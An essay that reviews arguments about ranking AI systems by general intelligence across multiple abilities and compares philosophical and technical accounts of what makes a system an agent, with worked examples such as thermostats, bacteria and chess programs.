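Chilson and Schwitzgebel also conclude that neither one odd failure nor one high score settles whether a system has general ability. If systems and tasks both lay on a single line, a system that failed an easy task would fail all the harder ones too, so one absurd mistake would show that it was far below us. Critics of image-recognition software have reasoned this way from adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, but the software mislabels them. Some critics concluded that the software had never learned the concepts. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas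 and colleagues found that such software responds consistently to features of images that people can't see. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this to show that they lack general intelligence. As for high scores, language models can beat the average person on IQ tests, but the evidence that IQ goes with wider abilities comes from people.

How much we can infer from one score depends on what we are comparing. Different benchmarks tend to rank AI models in a similar order, so a model that beats another on one benchmark will probably beat it on the next. We can't assume this when we compare a model with a person. A single failure can also make a system unsuitable for a particular use. For example, software that misreads a slightly altered stop sign shouldn't be used to drive a car, even if it is very capable in general.

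### Rankings that need no weights

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Of the three invented systems, Alder scored 90 on writing, 60 on planning and 10 on navigation; Birch scored 30, 55 and 85; and Cedar scored 20, 40 and 5. Alder and Birch each beat Cedar on every ability, so both dominate it and rank above it whatever weights we choose.

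Neither Alder nor Birch dominates the other, and the order depends on the rule:

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all three abilities counting equally | 53.3 | 56.7 | Birch |
| Average, writing counting for half and the others for a quarter each | 62.5 | 50.0 | Alder |
| Number of abilities on which it beats the other | 2 | 1 | Alder |

If writing and planning have equal weight, Alder leads as long as navigation counts for less than about 30% of the total. Two people who agree on all six scores will therefore disagree about which system is more intelligent if one thinks navigation should count for a quarter of the total and the other thinks it should count for a third.

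Dominance settles few comparisons when there are many abilities. Suppose two people picked at random take ten tests, scores on the tests are unrelated, and nobody ties. The chance that one beats the other on all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 500. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, roughly the usual figure for human mental tests, and scores follow a bell curve, the chance rises to 2 in 11. We still can't rank about four pairs in five without weights or some other rule.

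### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Counting the abilities on which each system leads avoids weights, but it can go round in a circle. Here are three more invented systems:

| System | Writing | Planning | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Fir | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Gorse | 20 | 80 | 50 |

Elm beats Fir on writing and planning. Fir beats Gorse on writing and navigation. Gorse beats Elm on planning and navigation. If whichever wins on most dimensions is more intelligent, then Elm is more intelligent than Fir, Fir than Gorse, and Gorse than Elm. Elections can produce the same circle, known as Condorcet's paradox.

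D’Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, make systematic use of this likeness to voting. They treat each dimension of a word such as "healthy", "athletic" or "intelligent" as if it were a voter ranking the candidates, and ask which results from the mathematics of voting carry over. The most famous is the theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Applied to abilities, it proves that no rule for ranking three or more systems can meet all of these conditions:

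- The rule uses only the order of the systems on each ability, and ignores the size of the gaps between them.
- It ranks every pair of systems, and its rankings never go round in a circle.
- It works for every possible set of profiles.
- If one system is better than another on every ability, it ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two systems depends only on how those two score.
- No single ability overrides all the others whenever two systems differ on it.

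If all six conditions applied to the word "intelligent", we could say that one system writes or plans better than another, but we could never rank systems by overall intelligence. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think at least one condition must be dropped. They find this limit implausible for most words of this kind, since people use such words successfully all the time.

They consider dropping the third condition. People with extremely high verbal ability and extremely poor spatial reasoning are rare, so a rule for "intelligent" might not need to cover them. But they point out that weaker versions of the condition still lead to impossibility. The argument from rarity is also much less convincing for AI, where such profiles are common.

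Dropping the second condition would allow the majority rule, which can produce circular rankings, or a rule that ranks systems only by dominance and leaves most pairs unranked. D'Ambrosio and Hedden prefer to drop the first condition. If we can measure the gaps on each ability, and compare a gap on one with a gap on another, then a weighted average meets all the other conditions. But infinitely many sets of weights meet them equally well, so D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that comparisons such as "more intelligent than" are often vague. A comparison is definitely true if every acceptable rule agrees on it, as with Alder and Cedar. Alder and Birch are a borderline case. D'Ambrosio and Hedden are inclined to say that one of the two must be at least as intelligent as the other, but that it is unsettled which, while other philosophers would say that neither is.

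Which rules are acceptable also depends on how we measure the abilities. A weighted average requires a common unit, so that ten points of writing can be worth ten points of planning. For dimensions such as length and mass, which have no common unit but each have a true zero, D'Ambrosio and Hedden cite a proof that, under some further plausible conditions, the rule has to multiply the scores, each raised to some power, instead of adding them. Switching from metres to feet then changes every combined score by the same factor and does not change the ranking. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* describes a further impossibility theorem, by Anna Khmelnitskaya, for cases where some dimensions have measurable gaps between scores and others have only an order. Intelligence could easily be such a case, if researchers count how many words a system remembers but can only rank its essays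 from best to worst.

A yes-or-no answer is still possible. D'Ambrosio and Hedden report a proposal by the linguist Galit Sassoon that people count as intelligent if they reach a certain standard on enough dimensions, where both the standard and the number of dimensions depend on context. If the standard is 50 and the number is two, Alder and Birch are intelligent and Cedar isn't. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object to using the same count for "more intelligent than", because a system with 95 on everything would then tie with one that had 55 on everything. That is a good objection, but it applies only to the comparison. Someone could reject every overall ranking and still use Sassoon's proposal to sort systems into two groups.

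### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to turn a profile of AI abilities into one number. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy of human abilities, specifies tasks for each, and makes each worth 10 points. A total of 100 counts as AGI.

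| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on the other three. Anyone who accepts these scores can therefore rank GPT-5 higher overall without deciding how much hearing matters compared with mathematics.

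The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 30 points with equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose to give priority to breadth. It would be 70 points if only reasoning counted, and zero if only speed and the two kinds of long-term memory counted. Nobody would defend either extreme, but the claim that GPT-5 is about twice as close to AGI as GPT-4 depends partly on the weights.

The AGI threshold is less arbitrary than the percentages below it, because a system with full marks on all ten abilities gets 100 however we weight them. The threshold still depends on the list of abilities, which leaves out movement and touch, and on the level of performance that earns full marks. Each ability can earn at most 10 points, so excellence at mathematics can make up for at most one missing ability.

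### When one score is zero

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average still lets strengths hide serious weaknesses. The alternative is a family of averages called generalised means. For *n* scores between 0 and 1, the formula is:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the *n*th root. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean. The lower *p* is, the lower the combined score for an uneven profile. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an arithmetic mean of 0.5, a geometric mean of 0.3 and a harmonic mean of 0.18.

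Fourati started from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the table, and obtained a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of 0%. For GPT-4, the total was 27% and both means were 0%. Fourati then averaged the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gave 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

The 16% needs explaining, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and the geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero. Fourati avoided this by replacing each zero with a floor of one millionth. Recalculating GPT-5's means from the ten scores in the table shows how much depends on that choice:

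| Value used in place of zero | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 57% | 39% | 9% |
| One thousandth | 57% | 31% | 1% |
| One millionth (Fourati's choice) | 57% | 15% | 0% |
| One billionth | 57% | 8% | 0% |
| Zero itself | 57% | 0% | 0% |

Fourati describes the floor as the lowest detectable ability, and chose a value small enough to leave the other scores unaffected. But no test of GPT-5's memory could distinguish an ability of one millionth from an ability of one hundredth, and raising the floor from the first to the second more than doubles the geometric mean. The 16% is therefore mostly a result of how Fourati handled the zero. A floor of one hundredth would also raise the combined figure from 24% to about 36%.

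A human example also suggests that this penalty is too severe. Suppose, to simplify, that someone like Henry Molaison, who reasoned well but could not form lasting memories, had full marks on nine of the ten abilities and zero for storing memories. With Fourati's floor, that person's geometric mean would be 25%, lower than that of a system that scored 30% on everything. Few people who met both would consider the system more intelligent.

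The result also depends on how finely we divide the abilities. Fourati's appendix breaks reasoning into five parts. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs, half marks for induction, and zero for adaptation (working out an unstated rule from feedback). Adaptation is worth only a tenth of the reasoning score, but taking a weighted geometric mean of the five parts lowers that score from 70% to 19%. In the same appendix, GPT-5 also got full marks for reading and writing and none for visual reasoning or spatial scanning, which is close to the profile that D'Ambrosio and Hedden thought unlikely in a person.

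Fourati is right that the ordinary average can conceal a complete failure, but anyone who reads the ten scores will see that failure. Fourati also concedes that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

As an outside check, Fourati compared GPT-5's 24% with its results on ARC-AGI-2. Two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18% on that test, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. But percentages from different tests can easily be close by chance. IntuitionLabs' *GPT-5.2 & ARC-AGI-2* (2025, later updated) reports that the best score on ARC-AGI-2 had reached 98% by April 2026. If the two measures tracked each other, the best models that spring would have had nearly full marks on all ten abilities, including memory.

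Both profiles are now out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and later models would surely score higher on some parts of the profile. The zero for adaptation looks especially dated. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra, as it played unfamiliar games, turned their mechanics into logical rules and kept track of them in its own shorthand.

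Astra's results are still uneven. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese article on what would count as the arrival of AGI, lists four of them: 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on complex professional tasks and 41.4% on office workflows. The article concludes that Astra is strongest where the rules are clear and someone can check the answer. That may be right, but these percentages alone aren't enough to show it, because the tests differ in difficulty. A score of 41% on a very hard test could reflect more ability than 98% on an easier one.

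### Abilities that support one another

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) compares intelligence to a biological species and argues that treating it as a checklist is a mistake. Members of a species share many features because they have common ancestors and breed with one another, but no feature is essential, and hybrids blur the boundaries between species. Philosophers call this a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. In people, abilities support one another. For example, someone whose working memory is under strain can rely on what they already know. If this is right, intelligence could be a real kind, as a species is, and still have borderline cases.

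It would also mean that some abilities matter more than others because more depends on them. Reynolds argues that a slow system can still learn, while one that can't retain anything can't build on its experience. The proposed weights combine two sources:

weight = *λ* × (link to the general factor in people) + (1 − *λ*) × (importance to other abilities)

Both quantities are shares that add up to 1 across the ten abilities. Reynolds would let *λ* vary between 0.6 and 0.9 and publish the resulting range of scores, so readers can see how much the choice of *λ* affects the score. An illustrative set of weights gives reasoning 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and speed 6%.

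Applying these weights to the table raises GPT-5's score from 57% to 64% and GPT-4's from 27% to 30%. This is odd, since Reynolds complained that equal weights were too generous to systems with no lasting memory. The scores rise because storing memories now gets a weight of only 7%, down from 10%. Reynolds offers the weights only as a starting point, but they show how hard it is to turn a conviction about what matters into numbers.

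The weights also come mainly from people, and abilities may depend on one another differently in a machine. A person who couldn't store memories would never learn calculus, but GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories, because its developers had trained it on mathematics beforehand. Reynolds acknowledges the problem and proposes weakening one ability in an AI system and measuring how far the others fall, an experiment that nobody could ethically perform on people.

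Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once. If a model scores 70% for reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the first score alone is misleading. Reynolds would also measure whether a system's profile keeps its shape under different conditions, whether it remembers what someone taught it in an earlier session, and whether it corrects its own mistakes. The measure of shape is the correlation between the old scores and the new ones. A system whose ten scores all fell by half would still have a perfect correlation, so this measure is useful only alongside the scores themselves.

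### Comparing each ability with people

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), proposes scoring AI systems on ten faculties without combining the scores into a total. The faculties are perception, generation (of speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem-solving, and social cognition. Researchers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of the sample that it outperformed.

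These percentages give the faculties a common unit, which the raw benchmark scores for Astra lack. But the unit depends on how people vary. If nearly everyone is about equally good at something, a slight improvement could carry a system past most of the sample. At the top of the scale, a system slightly better than the best person would get the same score as one vastly better.

The framework gives example profiles of three imaginary systems. The first falls below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties, which Burnell and colleagues call a significant weakness. The second is above the median on all ten, and the third reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. The second system would outscore a person with the median score on every faculty, so comparing the two doesn't require weighting the faculties. If the faculties correlate at 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, only about one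 person in eleven is above the median on all ten, and the rest have a significant weakness by this standard.

Nobody can draw up a reliable profile of this kind yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Researchers also disagree about what to test. Burnell and colleagues recommend assessing the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Reynolds is stricter, and holds that a model has learned nothing lasting if it "remembers" a user only because the software keeps feeding it the old conversation. The same chatbot could therefore score well for memory under Burnell and colleagues' approach and get zero under Reynolds's.

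### Weights for a purpose

Defenders of a single scale can reply that we usually have a reason for asking how intelligent a system is. A translation agency cares about writing, and a warehouse cares about finding the right shelf. If the agency gives writing most of the weight, Alder ranks above Birch, and the weights are no longer arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this reply, since they say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments "of interest".

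A purpose can also determine how far strengths should make up for weaknesses. A translator's excellent vocabulary can make up for slow typing, but no other strength can make up for a pilot's blindness. An ordinary average might suit the translator's job, while the pilot's needs a minimum score for eyesight. There is probably no single mean that is right for every case, so neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Fourati could have found one.

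This reply provides only a scale for each purpose, whereas realists such as those Oldenburg and colleagues describe wanted one ranking of all systems, based on a process common to them. The translation agency's ranking measures suitability for translation, and the agency might do better to try both systems on a few documents. Burnell and colleagues likewise insist that tests of cognitive faculties cannot replace testing a system on the work it will do.

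Realists have a stronger reply when abilities are correlated. If two abilities always rise and fall together, the ranking is the same however we weight them, so we can treat them as one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this in premise 4 of their argument, where a single number loses a lot of information only if correlations are weak. Zhu and others found strong correlations between abilities across language models, so most reasonable weights will put those models in a similar order, although closely matched models may still change places.

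The reply doesn't extend to comparisons between language models and people. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, the well-educated adult who sets the standard dominates GPT-5, but only because the scale stops at the adult's level. They describe current AI systems as far smarter than such people at some specific tasks. If the scale went higher, GPT-5 would outscore the adult on some dimensions but still score zero for storing memories, so neither would dominate the other.

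## What makes something an agent

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. A system can have an impressive profile of abilities without being an agent. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins solves a very hard problem, but it doesn't use its predictions to pursue a goal. People often assume that whether an AI system is an agent must have a yes-or-no answer, as they do with intelligence.

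In 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak and a strong sense of "agent", according to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025). In the weak sense, an agent works autonomously, interacts with other agents, responds to its environment and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. In the strong sense, it also has human-like properties such as beliefs, intentions and obligations. Facal notes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026) that AI researchers often call a system an agent without implying that it has a subjective point of view or is morally responsible for what it does.

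Some definitions tie agency closely to intelligence. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals, but they count any rule that turns a history into actions as an agent. Even a stone qualifies, because never doing anything is such a rule. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, by contrast, defines an agent as a being with a mind and goals, and the basic form of intelligence as what the mind of a rational agent produces, so nothing could be intelligent without being an agent. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, separates the two and counts bacteria as minimal agents, although they don't seem to be intelligent. Some views of chatbots also depend on this distinction. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described them as agents without intelligence. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial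 Agency* takes nearly the opposite view. It rejects the claim that they lack intelligence but questions whether they are agents.

Agency also differs from autonomy and consciousness. Tollon notes that in engineering, a system is autonomous if it works without much human control, while in ethics, autonomy is traditionally what makes people responsible for their actions. A robot that chose every movement at random would be autonomous in the engineering sense, but it would have no goals. Consciousness means having experiences, such as pain. Dung defines agency without mentioning consciousness, so that researchers can study whether a system is an agent before knowing whether it is conscious. He leaves open whether something could be a full agent without being conscious.

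### Acting for reasons

The standard account of action in philosophy comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on agency. In Davidson's version, an agent is something that can act intentionally, which has three conditions:

- it wants something, or favours it in some other way;
- it believes that acting in a certain way will help to bring that thing about;
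- this desire and this belief together cause it to act in that way.

In one of Davidson's examples, someone flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Lighting the room was intentional and alerting the prowler was not, but these are two descriptions of one action, and Davidson requires only that it was intentional under at least one of them. The third condition is harder to state exactly. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that letting go would do this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. A desire and belief have to cause an action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could specify what that way is.

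A thermostat has no desires or beliefs in the ordinary sense, and neither does a bacterium. Davidson thought that only creatures with a language could have beliefs, which rules out dogs and chess programs. Butlin (2023) is more generous, arguing in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which learn from rewards can reasonably be said to act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to look ahead. A chess program that has learned to judge positions and picks a move because of where it leads seems to fit this description. Dung replies that philosophers usually expect more, such as an ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them.

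Davidson's conditions may describe only the most sophisticated kind of agency. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that a spider walking across a table directs its own movements, unlike one whose legs somebody moves with strings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action places the spider's movements between involuntary behaviour and intentional action, and the autonomous acts of self-conscious people above intentional action.

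### Norms of the system's own

In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions that don't mention beliefs or desires:

- Individuality: the system itself creates the distinction between itself and its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings, because it can change the terms on which they interact.
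- Normativity: the system regulates this activity according to norms or goals of its own, which it can fail to meet.

Each condition excludes something that meets the other two, or comes close. A kitten warmed by its mother needs to stay warm, but it fails the second condition because the mother does the warming. Someone with Parkinson's disease is the source of her own tremors, but they fail the third condition because they serve no goal of hers. The second condition doesn't require the system to supply the energy. A person who dives off a cliff falls just as fast as one who slips, but the diver caused the fall by jumping. The third condition also excludes a planet, which can't fail to obey the law of gravity in the way a bacterium can fail to find food.

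A bacterium meets all three conditions. It builds and repairs its own membrane, it drives its own swimming, and the food it reaches keeps it alive. A thermostat switches the heating on and off, but its manufacturer made its boundary and its owner chooses the temperature. A chess program fails for similar reasons, since its programmers made winning its goal and it carries on in the same way if it loses.

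The formal definition describes an agent as a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, so that any of them would tend to run down if cut off from the rest. The agent must also adjust its interaction with its environment in ways that help keep some of these processes going. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger arguably meets this definition, because its motor needs current from the battery and the battery needs the motor to reach the charger. Barandiaran and colleagues could exclude it with a footnote that requires the adjustment to come from the system as a whole and not from a part that follows a fixed rule, but they admit that this requirement is difficult to make fully clear.

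They think being alive in conditions that require this kind of regulation is enough for agency but not necessary, since habits or social groups might sustain themselves in a similar way. Norms can also be psychological or cultural, which may explain how a hunger striker can be an agent while damaging her own body. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that these conditions can cover both groups and combinations of people and machines, while the account based on intentions can't.

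Barandiaran and colleagues classify each system in their examples as an agent or not, but they also accept that norms can be stronger or weaker, and that agency becomes more complex as an agent deals with a wider range of space and time. The point about space and time resembles Levin's scale of goals. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) applies the same approach to everything from the first self-maintaining cells to human autonomy.

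### Learning from rewards

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for the minimum that separates agents from other systems, and starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. For Dretske, a bird performs an action when it pecks at a red pellet because it has learned to connect the sight of red pellets with food. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels pictures, would also be an agent on this theory, since it learns to answer "panda" when it receives a picture of a panda. He therefore proposes that something is an agent if and only if:

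- at least some of its responses vary with the input it receives, and they do so because of a process that involves learning;
- this process is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and that it works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

AlexNet fails the second condition. In training, it receives the correct label for each picture, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system receives rewards, and its actions affect what it faces next. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation and corrects it by this error:

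error = reward + *γ* × (estimated value of the best next action) − (current estimate)

The number *γ* is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a learner can take 1 point at once, which ends the game, or make a quiet move that earns nothing but lets it win 10 points on the next turn. Its estimates start at zero, *γ* is 0.9, and it corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it makes the quiet move and then wins the 10 points, it raises its estimate for the winning action to 5. The next time it makes the quiet move, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so it raises its estimate for that move to 2.25. It now prefers the quiet move to the immediate point because the quiet move leads to a larger reward later.

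Learning from rewards isn't always enough to make a system an agent. On Butlin's view, a system that only has to learn which of several slot machines pays best is not generally an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces.

Butlin's conditions divide chess programs by their history. A program that learned by playing against itself, rewarded for winning, is an agent. A program that searches ahead using rules and a scoring method supplied by programmers is not, because it has learned nothing. A third program, trained to copy the first one's moves from a list of positions and correct moves, could play identically and still not be an agent, because it did not learn from the results of its moves.

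Butlin accepts that last verdict because he thinks goals, like the functions of hearts, depend on how something came about. The verdict will seem odd to anyone who judges systems by what they can do now. He also thinks reinforcement learners become agents gradually, as learning explains more of their behaviour, so the category has no sharp starting point.

On Butlin's account, a thermostat isn't an agent because it doesn't learn. The same condition seems to exclude a bacterium whose way of swimming is entirely inherited. But Butlin also writes that a goal can come from a history of learning or selection, and he leaves applying his view beyond machine learning to later work.

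### Taking the intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's account depends more on how we can best predict a system than on its history or inner workings. In what he calls the physical stance, we predict a system's behavior using the laws of physics and what we know of its make-up. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it should want and believe, and expect it to act accordingly. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict it this way, and nothing more is needed inside it.

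We gain nothing by treating a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground, because that doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. The intentional stance is far more practical than tracing a good chess program's calculations, since we can expect the program to escape from check and capture an undefended queen. The stance also works for a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact for which the stance makes sense.

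One objection is that prediction depends on who is predicting. Beings who could calculate the path of every particle wouldn't need to treat us as agents, but their existence wouldn't stop us from being agents. Dennett replied that such beings would miss a real pattern. There are countless physical ways to order shares from a stockbroker, and someone who saw only the particles wouldn't notice what they have in common. On this view, the observer's needs determine whether the intentional stance is worth taking, but the patterns that make it work exist regardless of who is observing.

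### A probability of being an agent

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that connects inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal that it pursues more or less efficiently. They then ask how probable each kind of description makes the behaviour they observed. If both kinds start with equal odds, the result is:

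P(agent) = P(behaviour, if agent) / [P(behaviour, if agent) + P(behaviour, if device)]

They tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and what is in front of it, while an agent tries to reach one of the balloons. The scores below are negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation.

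| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | almost 0% |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | almost 100% |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

For the straight path, the scores differ by about 6.9, so the behaviour is about 940 times more probable for an agent than for a device. The triangle that took the long way round also looks like an agent, because a system with no goal would have been very unlikely to reach that balloon.

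The 8% means that both descriptions explain the random triangle's path badly and the device description is slightly better, not that the triangle is 8% of an agent. For a thermostat, Orseau and colleagues think the two descriptions are about equally simple, since "start heating if the temperature is too low" is no longer than "keep the temperature close to the setting". A bacterium may be similar, because a short rule about when to change direction explains much of its swimming. Orseau and colleagues contrast the thermostat with the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves. That part reacts to the board without looking ahead, but its goal of winning is much simpler to describe than the enormous list of numbers that determines its reactions. The same would be true of a chess program of this kind.

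The result depends heavily on which goals the observer considers. On one path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned and went to the green one. If the observer assumes an agent can change its goal, the agent score is 30.3 against 64.5 for a device, and the triangle is almost certainly an agent. If the observer assumes an agent must keep one goal, the agent score rises to 92.1, and the triangle is almost certainly a device.

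Orseau and colleagues also considered allowing every device that a computer could simulate, with shorter programs treated as more probable at the outset. But one such program is a general planner plus a goal, so a device description never needs to be much longer than an agent description. They suggest penalising devices for the time they take to compute. Everything might then look like an agent, because agents are not penalised for the time they spend planning, so they would also penalise agents for complicated goals. These adjustments are reasonable, but they require someone to decide how hard it should be to count as an agent.

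### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that behaviour alone can mislead. A rock that happens to be the right size for a pipe blocks it perfectly, but the rock wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt how they act if their actions influenced the world differently.

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left with a probability of 10%. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

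Head right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Head left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

So the mouse should head right. If the experimenters swap the probabilities of the two cheese locations and give the mouse enough trials to notice, it should start heading left. It should also head left if they keep the original probabilities but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way. The mouse is an agent if it changes its behaviour in these ways, but not if it always goes right.

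The method can also identify the mouse's goal. The experimenters change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues represent these experiments as a causal diagram, with arrows from the rules that govern the ice and the cheese to the rule that governs the mouse's choices.

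If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Bacteria seem to be similar. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swim towards some chemicals that they can barely use as food. A single bacterium might never stop doing this, but natural selection could change the response over many generations.

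Kenton and colleagues' test and Butlin's can give opposite verdicts on chess programs. Suppose the rules change so that checkmating the opponent loses the game. A program that learned by self-play and no longer learns will go on giving checkmate, so Kenton and colleagues generally wouldn't count it as an agent unless its training process is included. Butlin still would, because its moves come from the right kind of learning. A program that searches ahead but never learned anything would fail Butlin's test. It would avoid giving checkmate as soon as somebody entered the new rule, so it might pass Kenton and colleagues' test, if entering the rule counts as informing the program and not as redesigning it. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead proposes that the essential property of an agent is an internal one, the ability to model the outcomes of its possible actions. A program that searches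 ahead does this for every move it considers, while a thermostat doesn't do it at all.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that the causal method can give different answers for the same causal system. Researchers can draw the system with or without separate variables for the rules that govern it, and the method finds an agent in only one of the two drawings. The paper also criticises the method as theoretical because it is hard to apply in practice. Adaptation can also be partial. A mouse might notice that the cheese has moved but never learn about the ice, so even a test with a yes-or-no result could depend on an ability that comes in degrees.

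### Five dimensions of agency

Dung argues that no single account captures everything people want from agency, and treats several accounts as dimensions of a profile. Goal-directedness means seeking or maintaining certain states in many different situations. Autonomy means starting one's own activity and, at higher levels, relying on learning more than on a designer's knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. Planning covers how far ahead a system can pursue a goal, and requires it to have learned that some things are useful steps towards others. Intentionality, which is closest to Davidson's account, means acting for reasons the system can reflect on.

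The table applies these criteria to the three examples, taking a chess program that learned by self-play.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | borderline | minimal | at least minimal |
| Autonomy | minimal | minimal | some, through learning |
| Efficacy | some, over the heating | some, over its surroundings | low, limited to the board |
| Planning | none | none | some |
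| Intentionality | none | none | none or very little |

Dung allows "more of an agent" to mean either more agency on one dimension or dominance across all five. The chess program is ahead of the bacterium on planning but behind it on efficacy, so neither is more of an agent overall. Efficacy can differ greatly between systems that are otherwise alike. Dung concludes that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have less agency on this dimension but remain high on all the others.

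Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, use a different set of eight dimensions, each with ordered levels starting at non-agentic. Ordered levels are easier to assign than numerical scores, but they don't show how far apart two systems are, so there is no sound way to average the levels.

### A minimum with degrees above it

Dung's profile has an entry condition. He argues that a system needs at least minimal goal-directedness to have any value above zero on the other dimensions, so a system without it isn't an agent at all. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets a longer "agenthood minimum" of five elements, each of which must be present at least in part:

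- perception of the situation;
- intent, meaning what the system is committed to;
- inference about what matters here and now, and why;
- constraint, meaning limits on what it may do;
- feedback that revises the other elements in the light of what happens.

Above this minimum, agency is a matter of degree and depends on how fully each element is present. Ferreira is especially interested in whether a system can judge when to act. For example, an assistant might notice a serious warning from its user's workplace, messages about a school event, and a sign that the user hasn't moved for hours. It may be able to handle all three and still fail the user by interrupting three times. Ferreira offers this as a theory and reports no experiments.

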